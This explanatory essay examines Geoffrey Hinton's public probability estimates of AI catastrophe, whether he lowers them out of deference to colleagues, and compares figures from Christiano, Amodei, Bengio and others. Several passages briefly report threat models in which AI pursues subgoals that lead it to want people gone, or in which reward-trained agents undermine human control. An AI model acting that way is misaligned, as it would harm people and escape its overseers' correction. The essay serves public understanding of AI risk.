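# Geoffrey Hinton and other public figures who lower their stated probability of AI catastrophe out of regard for colleagues

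## What Hinton has said about the risk, from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023 after more than ten years and has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could end human life.

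In June 2024 Hinton took questions at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. About 38 minutes into the recording, he said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent likely, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He then offered 10 to 20 percent as the "plausible thing that takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He added that people certainly have a good chance of surviving and had better think very hard about how to do it.

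In his answer, Hinton did not say whose opinions had brought his figure down from above 50 percent. Earlier in the session he had mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, and had put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It companion site to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, corrects that number in a footnote and calls five nines an insane degree of confidence. Yudkowsky's opinion, if Hinton counted it, would have raised Hinton's figure.

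A number of this kind is called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online circles that discuss AI risk and spread widely in 2023, and people who use it often have different outcomes and time spans in mind. Hinton's figure above 50 percent is his own estimate, meaning the probability a person reaches from the arguments and evidence before giving weight to what colleagues think. His figure of 10 to 20 percent is an adjusted estimate, which a person gives after moving their own estimate toward colleagues' opinions. Making that adjustment is a form of deference, which means changing what one believes or says because people one considers competent think differently.

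### Two readings of the METR answer

Hinton's answer leaves it unclear whether he changed his belief about the risk or only the number he stated. On the belief reading, he thought in June 2024 that the risk was 10 to 20 percent. His own analysis of the arguments had put it above 50 percent, but he took other able people's lower estimates as evidence that he had made a mistake. On the reticence reading, he still believed the risk was above 50 percent and chose to give the public a lower number.

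Someone who believes that catastrophe is more likely than not has reason to accept far greater sacrifices to prevent it than someone who puts the chance at 15 percent. A government that asks Hinton for advice would therefore want to know which view he holds.

Some of Hinton's wording supports the reticence reading. He used the present tense for the higher figure, along with "actually", which people commonly use to distinguish what they think from what they usually reveal. His phrase "I don't say that" is about what he says. If he had given up the higher figure, he would more naturally have said that he used to think so, or that he would think so if he had only his own reasoning to go on.

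The word "plausible" supports the belief reading. People call a figure plausible when it might well be true, and Hinton said that the opinions of others made this one plausible. His closing remark about a good chance of survival also fits survival odds of 80 or 90 percent better than odds below even, though a person facing a 55 percent risk might still speak that way. The word "because" doesn't favor either reading, since other people's lower estimates could equally be a reason to doubt one's own figure or to keep quiet about it.

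METR posted the recording publicly, so the figure was not a secret on either reading. At most, Hinton was more reticent about it with general audiences than with people who study AI risk professionally.

The wording alone slightly favors the reading that Hinton was being reticent. The best evidence that he was stating what he believed is a principle he had urged on someone else seven months before the session.

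### The dated figures

Hinton's numbers refer to several different outcomes, and only some of them come with a time span.

| Date and occasion | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Other people's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | Declined to give one | AI wiping out humanity | None | None reported |
| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None reported | None reported |
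| June 2024, METR | Above 50%, then 10–20% | "Existential threat" | None | The stated reason for the lower figure |
| December 2024, BBC radio | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None reported |
| 2025, press interview | 10–20% | AI taking over | None reported | Agrees with Elon Musk |
| June 2025, podcast | 10–20% | AI wiping people out | None | Yann LeCun and Yudkowsky as the two extremes |
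| July 2025, AI for Good | 20% | Catastrophic outcomes | 20 years | Disagrees with LeCun |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI killing everyone | Perhaps 10 years or less | Asked about another researcher's figure |
| October 2026, the Guardian | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades | None reported |

In March 2023, while still at Google, Hinton declined to give a specific probability. In a CBS interview transcribed in the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he laughed, put the probability somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and would say only that it was "not inconceivable." He was worried about a political system in which everybody would need to be sensible. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, from May 2024, he said he had become acutely aware of the existential threat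 at the beginning of 2023. He also corrected the usual account of why he left Google, saying that he was 75 and thought he should retire anyway, and that talking about the dangers was a further reason.

Hinton gave the figure of about 10 percent later that year. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the outcome as catastrophic consequences for humanity, which is broader than extinction. The article does not connect the number with his colleagues' views.

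### The exchange with LeCun

Hinton brought colleagues' opinions into the argument in November 2023, when he criticised Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award. LeCun thought the risk of AI taking over was minuscule. According to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, Hinton objected that this meant relying heavily on one's own judgement and giving only "a miniscule weight" to what "many other equally qualified experts" believed.

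Hinton thinks LeCun's estimate is flawed because it gives too little weight to other experts' opinions. If LeCun took them as seriously as they deserve, his probability would have to rise. By the same reasoning, a person whose own estimate is above 50 percent, and who knows many equally qualified people with lower ones, has to lower it. Hinton did this at METR, or at least gave the number that doing it would produce. This is the strongest support for the belief reading, because it would be odd for Hinton to accuse LeCun of misjudging the risk by ignoring colleagues and then, seven months later, to treat colleagues' opinions as only a matter of tact.

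LeCun replied at once by challenging an assumption behind the worry about AI. In a post from the same period, reported by VentureBeat, he allowed that some technology leaders were sincerely afraid but thought them wrong. He accused them of believing that superhuman AI was just around the corner and would have all the characteristics of current language models. He also accused them of having a superiority complex for thinking that they could be allowed to build such systems but the general public could not. This suggests an answer to Hinton, though LeCun did not spell it out. If many experts start from the same mistaken premise, their number is not evidence for it, and a dissenter who has found the mistake has little reason to change position.

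Applying the rule also requires deciding which experts are equally qualified. In the dispute that VentureBeat described, four prominent researchers on friendly terms split evenly. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 prize, were highly concerned, while LeCun and Andrew Ng, who did pioneering work on image recognition at Google, thought the fears overblown. Taking those four views into account would lower a high estimate much more than, presumably, would the views of the 24 experts, including Hinton and Bengio, who had just published a joint proposal for managing AI risks. It is unclear from the phrase Hinton used at METR, "everybody I know", which group he had in mind.

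### From June 2024 to the end of 2025

Two weeks before Hinton's METR session appeared, BNN Bloomberg (2024) ran an interview with him under a headline about a 50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity. The METR figure, a risk above 50 percent, was for AI wiping out humanity. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If AI has to become smarter than people before it can destroy them, then destruction can't be more likely than being outsmarted over the same period. The figures can both be right only if they cover different periods, or if the METR figure assumes that AI smarter than people will arrive. Given his later remarks about guessing, though, Hinton was perhaps most likely speaking loosely both times.

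On BBC radio in December 2024, Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent and said that AI was advancing much faster than he had expected. Newspapers reported this as an increase, which it was compared with the 10 percent he gave in 2023, but the range was the same as the adjusted estimate in his METR answer that June. The press reports, at least, left out his earlier explanation that the figure made room for other people's opinions.

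Hinton repeated the range in 2025 interviews, but on different grounds. TechSpot reported that he agreed with Elon Musk on a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over, and that he called it "just a wild guess". An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people die, so it is a broader category than extinction. If the numbers were exact and covered the same period, giving both outcomes the same range would imply that nearly every takeover ends in extinction. Hinton has probably never meant anything so definite. In a CBS interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he made a far weaker claim with some confidence, that the probability of machines getting much smarter than people and taking control is "very likely more than 1%".

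Hinton gave his fullest explanation in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He described two positions, both of which he called extreme. LeCun, whom he called a friend, thinks that people build these systems and will always control them, while Yudkowsky is confident that they will wipe everyone out. Asked which he would bet on, Hinton said that the probability lay in between, but he did not know where. He said he often gives 10 to 20 percent, but "that's just gut based on the idea that we're still making them". He added that people are ingenious, and that if enough smart people do enough research with enough resources, they may find a way to build AI that never wants to harm anyone.

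Hinton mentions colleagues in this answer too, but at METR their opinions lowered his number. On the podcast, LeCun and Yudkowsky mark the ends of a range so wide that almost any figure would fall inside it, and Hinton places himself in the lower part because he thinks the builders still have time to solve the problem. Someone could give that reason for an estimate made without regard to colleagues' opinions, so the podcast figure may not be an adjusted estimate at all. Hinton's own estimate may have fallen in the intervening year, or he may have grown used to a number and given a new reason for it when asked, and the transcript does not show which.

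A month later, at the AI for Good summit, he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years at 20 percent, the top of the range. The figure comes from a summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which also describes him disagreeing with LeCun. The summary is machine-made, so its wording may not be exact.

### The statements of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Hinton appeared on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The day before, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that AI had a better than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese account based on Business Insider's reporting, Hinton said that 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate, although nobody really knows how to arrive at a reasonable one, and that it would be silly to say 1 percent. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire,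 was audibly shocked that he broadly agreed with Coxon.

Hinton's dismissal of 1 percent as "silly" is hard to reconcile with his complaint against LeCun. He had said on the podcast that some people put the risk below 1 percent, and had named LeCun immediately afterwards. If such people are equally qualified, their opinions should count for something, but "silly" suggests that by 2026 Hinton gave them very little weight. Perhaps he defers to colleagues in the middle of the range and discounts those at the ends, though he has never stated such a rule.

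He also told *Newsnight* that the danger had moved closer. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 years or even less. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance of extinction over 30 years works out at about 0.35 percent a year. A 10 percent chance over 10 years works out at about 1.05 percent a year, which would add up to about 27 percent over 30 years. On that assumption, the 10 percent he gave in 2026 is more pessimistic than the 10 to 20 percent he gave in December 2024, although it looks milder. But the risk may well not be constant. If nearly all the danger lies in the few years when AI first overtakes people, an earlier date brings the risk forward without making it larger. Hinton's reported words don't settle which assumption is right.

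*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported later that September that Hinton thinks no malicious person is needed for AI to end humanity. In his account, an AI mainly tries to achieve whatever goal people give it, and it may derive subgoals, intermediate aims that help it get there, which lead it to want people gone. This argument is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not yield a percentage, and Hinton does not claim that it does.

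He was more explicit about this in the Guardian in October 2026, when he answered criticism from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. 凤凰网's article on that interview gives 10 to 20 percent for extinction in the next few decades, a longer span than the one he had mentioned on *Newsnight* a month before. Hinton denied that he was predicting anything and said he gives a number to convey that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening. He compared the seriousness of the risk to that of a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. He said nobody knows how serious the risk is.

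This casts doubt on both readings of the METR answer, since each assumes that the 10 to 20 percent reflects a definite probability, either Hinton's considered one or a discreet substitute for it. If he chose the range mainly because it makes people pay attention, it may not have come from any calculation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likewise says that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But a remark made in October 2026 is weak evidence about what Hinton was doing in June 2024, when he did say where the range came from.

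Hinton was still giving warnings in November 2026, when he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that the "alien beings" now being built could threaten mankind. As far as press reports and transcripts show, though, he has never repeated the figure above 50 percent, or again cited the views of everybody he knows as his reason for giving a lower one. His silence is equally consistent with his having changed his mind and with his keeping the higher figure to himself, as he said he did.

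## Christiano, Amodei and others: similar figures reached in other ways

Several other people put the risk from AI between 10 and 25 percent, close to the range Hinton gives in public. If they too had lowered a higher figure out of regard for colleagues, the habit Hinton described in his METR answer would be common. The best-documented comparison is with Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

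### Four figures from one person

A figure of 10 to 20 percent for Christiano was already circulating in March 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) includes it in a list that runs from 2 percent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90 percent for Yudkowsky. The list follows a remark about human extinction, so readers would probably read Christiano's figure as the chance that everyone dies.

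Christiano gave two figures on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless on 24 April 2023, in the episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quotes both: a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Bove's headline uses the lower figure. The podcast's own write-up, Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, mentions only the 10 to 20 percent figure and describes the outcome as catastrophic for the human race, which could fit either estimate.

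Three days after the episode, Christiano published a short post listing his figures. He said he wrote it largely because people had misread the numbers he gave on a podcast. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labor obsolete and "most humans" as more than half.

| Figure | Outcome | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | None given |
| 20% | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11 points from takeover, 9 from other causes such as more destructive war or terrorism |
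| 22% | AI takeover | 15 points for systems that humans build, 7 for later systems that AI builds |
| 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 22 points from takeover, 9 from the other deaths, 15 from other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

The outcomes overlap, so adding the four figures would count some futures twice. The 22 points for takeover already include the 11 for deaths in a takeover, so the total of 46 includes only the remaining 9 points from the second row. On these numbers, half of the takeover probability is for futures in which most people survive the first ten years. Christiano thought survival would depend mainly on whether the AI systems in control cared even a little about humans, and he saw several plausible reasons why they might.

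A journalist can therefore quote Christiano's probability that AI kills most people as 11 or 20 percent, depending on whether a war made worse by AI counts. His probability that people lose control is 22 percent, and his probability of any irreversible disaster is 46 percent, more than four times the lowest figure. Each figure is correct for some meaning of "doom". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the 20 and the 46 but leaves out the 22. Even attentive readers had been mistaken about his views, including one commenter who put the probability of any irreversible disaster at 80 to 90 percent and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20 than to 50.

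Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. One significant figure is enough to distinguish 20 percent from 30, but half of one presumably is not, so his 20 and 22 percent differ only in what they measure. He also said he might answer the same question with 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually because his belief is vague and only sometimes because he has learned something. He said that only his 15 percent figure, for human-built systems, was really related to his day job. He did not recommend deferring to that figure, and definitely not to the others. Anyone who adjusts their own estimate in the way Hinton described may therefore be giving weight to the views of people who would rather they didn't.

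### An average over possibilities

Christiano's replies to comments help explain why his takeover figure falls in the middle. One reader thought disaster at least 95 percent likely if society failed to intervene effectively. Christiano answered that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that the arguments for treating it as a strong default had not persuaded him. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

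One can roughly reconstruct the estimate from that suggestion by assuming, for simplicity, that an easy problem brings almost no risk of takeover. The overall probability of takeover is then the probability that the problem is real and hard multiplied by the probability of takeover if it is. If the second probability is twice the overall figure, the first must be one half. On this reconstruction, 22 percent is the average of about 44 percent if the problem is hard and nearly zero if it is easy.

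Hinton's lower figure at METR also fell between high and low estimates, but those estimates came from different people. Christiano was averaging over different ways the world might be, which he would have had to do even without knowing any other researcher's views.

His figures also account for efforts to prevent takeover. He put the risk of takeover by human-built systems at 15 percent with the efforts he expected and about 50 percent with none. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90 percent likely, though he doubted that this scenario was fully coherent. Much of the difference between a high figure and a moderate one therefore comes from a forecast of what companies and governments will do.

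Deference could still have influenced Christiano's view, since a person may be unsure how hard a problem is because able people disagree about it. But Christiano did not give that reason. He said he had little sympathy for confidence that the problem was real and hard, and equally little for confidence that it was not real or was easy, which sounds like a judgement of the arguments.

Paul Christiano kept his estimate when an interviewer raised his colleagues' opinions in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that failure to align AI made the future 10 percent worse in expectation. The figure, which he called made up, measures lost value rather than the probability of extinction. When the interviewer, Asya Bergal, remarked that it was lower than many other people's, Christiano agreed, saying it was lower than that of anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research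 Institute but higher than that of almost everyone in the world at large. He attributed part of the gap to his narrower definition of the problem and defended the rest with arguments.

Christiano's main argument was that disaster requires several things to go wrong. It could be avoided if there is no serious problem, if people cope with the problem by trial and error, if they solve it on paper in advance, or if they decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. He gave odds of about two to one that a non-trivial problem exists, and at least one chance in three of a solution on paper. If we assume, for illustration, that trial and error and declining to build each have an even chance of working, the risk is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 11 percent. Christiano did not claim to have calculated it this way, and he pointed out that the factors are not independent. An incompetent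 society is more likely to fail at all of them, while partial success at one can make up for weakness in another.

He did say that learning more about "the views of people" could change his mind. In context he was talking about the institutions that will have to deal with AI, and what people in them believe is evidence of how they will act. A forecaster can use opinions in this way without deferring to them. For example, a forecaster who learns that officials are worried may lower an estimate of the risk because worried officials take precautions, while one who deferred to the officials would raise it.

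Christiano also admitted that he sometimes anchors on numbers he has given before. He joked that if an interviewer told him he had once said 85 percent, he would reply that it was really probably 82. Hinton may stick to 10 to 20 percent for a similar reason.

### Christiano's figures in September 2026

Christiano joined the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI on 9 September 2026, the day Hinton appeared on *Newsnight*. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement included a short comment from him, in which he called alignment a difficult technical problem and gave no percentage. In Christiano (2026), *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which corresponds to AI takeover, at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He wrote that most people could die if they permanently lost control of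 superintelligent AI.

The two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. With a 4 percent risk in the first year, the world has a 96 percent chance of getting through it. If it does, the risk over the next two years must be about 11.5 percent for the three-year total to reach 15 percent. That is close to 6 percent a year.

The 15 percent also resembles his 2023 figure for takeover by human-built systems, but it is more pessimistic because it covers only three years and excludes any later risk. The 2023 figure covered the whole period until human intellectual work was basically obsolete, however long that took. Christiano thought that fully automating AI research could easily take from several months to several years, so he presumably also assigned substantial probability to disasters after 2029.

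He called these estimates "all-things-considered", a phrase that people who discuss forecasting often use for a number that includes other people's opinions as well as one's own analysis. This is the closest his published figures come to a sign of deference. But he had used the same phrase earlier, when a reader asked whether his 2023 estimates assumed that people would try to prevent disaster, and he explained then that it meant the estimates included those efforts. He has not published a figure from before any adjustment, so nobody can tell whether his colleagues' views changed his estimates.

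Christiano does mention colleagues in the statement, writing that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI and elsewhere had expressed concern about rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He also wrote that a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had resonated with him. These people share his worry, so adjusting toward their views would probably have raised his estimate. But he bases his case on two arguments: that automated research could produce superintelligent systems very quickly, and that training agents to collect as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control.

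His new position may have affected his wording. Commenters responding to his remarks on public communication thought he was writing more softly because he was now a director, and some objected. That would be restraint because of his job rather than regard for colleagues. The commenters were also discussing his tone, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he lowered his percentages.

### Amodei's 10 to 25 percent

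On *The Logan Bartlett Show* in October 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) quotes the remark but reports it as a one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity, using only the top of his range and replacing a broader outcome with extinction.

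Amodei was asked for his p(doom) at an Axios event in September 2025. He said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really, really well. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he had given the 25 percent figure before, although in October 2023 it had been his upper limit. In June 2026 he reaffirmed a range of 10 to 25 percent for civilizational collapse and argued that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it, according to the summary published with the transcript of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

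These three statements describe different outcomes, so they shouldn't be read as a rise and then a fall. Civilization could collapse, for example, without humanity dying out. In 2023 and 2025 Amodei also divided all of the probability between disaster and success (in 2023 he gave the good outcome 75 to 90 percent). Someone choosing numbers carefully would probably have left some for a merely disappointing future. In all three statements, he treats the chance of disaster as substantial but well below even.

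In his reported remarks, Amodei does not give colleagues' opinions as a reason for his figure, so deference is not documented in his case. The evidence is thin, because news reports quote a sentence or two from long conversations, and he may have explained himself more fully elsewhere. In another part of the Bloomberg interview, he praised Silicon Valley for encouraging people with a coherent vision to pursue it even "if all the experts are against you". This is weak evidence against deference, because he was talking about which ideas to work on, and a person can back an unpopular project while accepting the experts' odds that it will fail.

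Amodei can also warn without giving a percentage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his long essay of January 2026 argues through examples. In one, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027. The Axios article includes his forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but no probability of catastrophe.

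### Bengio, Leike and others

Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he had arrived at a probability of around 20 percent that AI "turns out catastrophic". In remarks quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he said he had spent weeks asking people to convince him not to worry, and nobody had managed it. He wanted arguments he could check himself, whereas Hinton at METR gave weight to the fact that other people's numbers were lower. Bengio presumably also knew that many colleagues were less worried, but he did not present his 20 percent as a concession to them.

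Jan Leike, who has led alignment work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, comes closest to taking a figure from someone else. In 2023 an interviewer told him that their own p(doom) was between 10 and 90 percent, and Leike said he would probably give that range too. He had not given a different number first, so he had nothing to adjust. The range also includes nearly every figure in this section, so agreeing to it committed him to little more than the view that neither disaster nor safety is close to certain.

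No one else quoted on the site gives both a personal estimate and one adjusted for other people's views. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20 percent, "off the top of my head". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his own estimate had risen from about 20 percent to above 80 percent in two years. Hinton gave weight to the opinions of less worried colleagues, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to discount such opinions. He put doom at 70 percent and called people below about 20 percent very unreasonable.

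| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Stated basis | Are colleagues cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | June 2024 | Above 50%, then 10–20% | "Existential threat" | Opinions of everybody he knows, for the lower figure | Yes, as the reason for lowering it |
| Christiano | August 2019 | 10% | Expected loss of the future's value through failed alignment | Several chances to avoid disaster | Yes, but he keeps his number |
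| Christiano | April 2023 | 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% | From deaths in a takeover to any irreversible damage | Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty; expected prevention | No |
| Christiano | September 2026 | 4% in one year, 15% in three | Irreversible loss of control | Automated AI research; reward-based training | As sharing his concern |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None reported | None reported |
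| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilizational collapse | None reported | None reported |
| Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | Catastrophe | Nobody had argued him out of worrying | Only as people he asked for arguments |
| Leike | 2023 | 10–90% | p(doom), undefined | None reported | Agrees with the interviewer's range |

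## Should a public figure publish the lowered number?

Of the people quoted so far, only Hinton has said outright that he gives a lower number because others are less worried. Someone in his position can publish the adjusted estimate, the unadjusted one, both, or neither, and capable people defend each choice.

### The adjusted estimate

The simplest reason to publish the lower number is that the speaker believes it. Suppose Hinton's own reasoning leads him to 55 percent, and he then learns that a dozen people who know as much as he does have studied the same question and mostly arrived at about 10 percent. They may all have missed something, or he may have made a mistake, and he can't tell which. If he takes seriously the possibility that the mistake is his, his probability falls, and telling the BBC 55 percent would misreport what he thinks. Hinton reasoned much like this when he accused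 LeCun of giving other experts too little weight.

Another reason is the effect on the audience. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, warns against leaning too heavily on one pessimist, though it grants that newcomers are right to give some weight to a person who has spent years on the subject. It describes a cascade in which people adopt an extreme view from a few prominent figures and pass it on to others. According to the post, exaggerated estimates of doom can lead people to neglect other risks, make them anxious, and give the field a reputation for being irrational or cultish.

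Hinton reaches far more people than any forum writer. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes a friend who had resisted the arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke up, and concludes that the friend should not have changed their view so much on one expert's word. A speaker who expects listeners to overreact this way can correct for it by giving them a figure that already takes other experts' opinions into account.

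### One's own estimate

Yudkowsky made the opposite case in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that people who disagree with experts should assume they are wrong. He answers that one can investigate how reliable a group is by looking at its incentives. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. Central bankers get no comparable reward for being right, and Yudkowsky thought an outsider who had followed the economists' arguments could reasonably conclude that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight.

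On this view, Hinton should have asked why his colleagues' estimates were low before he moved toward them. The incentives around AI risk are poor, because nobody gets early feedback on a forecast of extinction and many of the researchers work for companies that profit from building AI systems. Even to be modest, Hinton had to decide whose opinions to count, using the same judgement he was trying to correct.

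Listeners who hear only the adjusted figure also can't fully check the reasoning behind it, because it rests partly on the unstated reasons of unnamed acquaintances. If they heard Hinton's own reasons for thinking that smarter machines will take control, they could examine them and perhaps find a flaw. And a government that consults ten experts learns most if they reached their conclusions separately, since otherwise it may count the same opinion twice.

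Yudkowsky's own forecasts show how trusting one's own judgment can go wrong. *On Deference* recalls that in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it virtually certain that people would misuse it. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. The post acknowledges that it chose unflattering examples. They don't refute his argument about incentives, but anyone who applied that argument to themselves as confidently as he made forecasts then would have been badly wrong, and moving toward more conventional opinion would have helped.

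### Both figures, labelled

In a 2022 post on reporting AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability), Sam Clarke asked people who give a date to make clear whom they are deferring to. A speaker who applied this advice to the risk of catastrophe would state both their own estimate and their adjusted one, and name the people or groups whose views account for the difference.

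Hinton's answer at METR came close, but he didn't say whose opinions he had counted or how much weight he gave them. With those details, a listener could have accepted the adjustment, rejected it, or redone it with a different set of experts.

Labelling both numbers answers most of the arguments on either side, because it reports the speaker's considered belief without hiding the judgement behind it. However, one number can easily be quoted without the other. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and leaves out the rest. Labelling also doesn't help anyone who wants to keep the higher figure quiet. For a speaker who is sincere about both numbers, though, it looks like the best policy, and it takes only one extra sentence.

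### No number

Jensen Huang thinks Hinton should stop giving figures altogether. When Ezra Klein asked about Hinton's estimate on his podcast in September 2026, Huang replied that the 10 percent had no grounding in science or research. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He called such predictions hurtful and said they might scare young people out of going to college by convincing them that AI will take the jobs they would train for. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible.

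Huang objects to attaching a probability to the end of humanity when nobody has measured anything that would support one. He doesn't deny that AI can be unsafe. In the same interview he described containment and alignment as engineering problems, and said that if laboratories really cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

Hinton answered him in the 13 October Guardian interview where he denied making predictions and likened the risk to a vehicle nobody would board, which is a bus in the English wording that Constantin (2026) quotes in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Hinton also said that a few years ago people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". He said that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over.

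Hinton had already conceded much of Huang's premise. In August he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability. The two men disagree about what to do given that uncertainty. Bus companies can calculate crash rates from their records, but nobody will ever have such records for human extinction, so a rule that permits only measured probabilities would forbid any warning about it until it was too late. Huang's confidence that engineers will solve the problem has no measured basis either. But his criticism of false precision is sound. Averaging in colleagues' guesses doesn't turn Hinton's guess into a measurement, and a listener who hears "10 to 20 percent" may well assume that somebody calculated it.

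A different objection, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is that a single p(doom) conceals how much depends on what society does. One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but will not. If most pessimists hold the second view but everyone assumes they hold the first, their numbers could discourage the efforts that would save people. The site prefers several probabilities, each assuming a different response. Christiano, for example, gave 15 percent with the efforts he expected and about 50 percent with none. The objection applies to both of Hinton's figures, since he attached no such condition to either.

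In the essay *varieties of doom*, the author politely declines to publicly give anything that people could interpret as a p(doom), at least until after explaining seven morally distinct layers of what people fear. The outermost layer is a subjective sense that the social world is ending, as machines come to satisfy every human desire better than other people do. Someone who dreads that and someone who dreads extinction might give the same percentage but mean very different things by it.

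### Are the colleagues equally qualified?

Hinton's adjustment makes sense only if the colleagues with lower estimates are about as good at this question as he is. Prizes can't settle whether they are, because he and LeCun share the Turing Award and disagree almost completely. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* assesses how much weight Hinton, Bengio and LeCun deserve. It notes in their favor that each has 30 to 40 years of experience and that they backed neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many weighted connections, when most of the field preferred to program with explicit symbols and rules. But it ranks them below the researchers who build current models in knowledge of how those models work in detail. It also expresses doubt that anyone is an expert on the future of AI in the way that physicists were on the atomic bomb.

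If everyone is a poor judge of the question, Hinton is too, so he still has reason to defer. Equally poor judges have as much reason to average their estimates as equally good ones do, but less reason to be confident in the result. Christiano, who advised readers not to defer to his numbers, would presumably agree.

The lowered number also depends heavily on who counts as a colleague. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading machine-learning conferences, in which 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The median respondent therefore gave less than 10 percent. If Hinton treats people like these as his equals, their views lower a figure above 50 percent considerably. If he counts only those who have spent years on AI risk, the reduction is much smaller, since several of them are at least as worried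 as he is. Nobody has shown that technical skill in machine learning brings much skill at foreseeing its consequences.

### Hinton's record as a dissenter and forecaster

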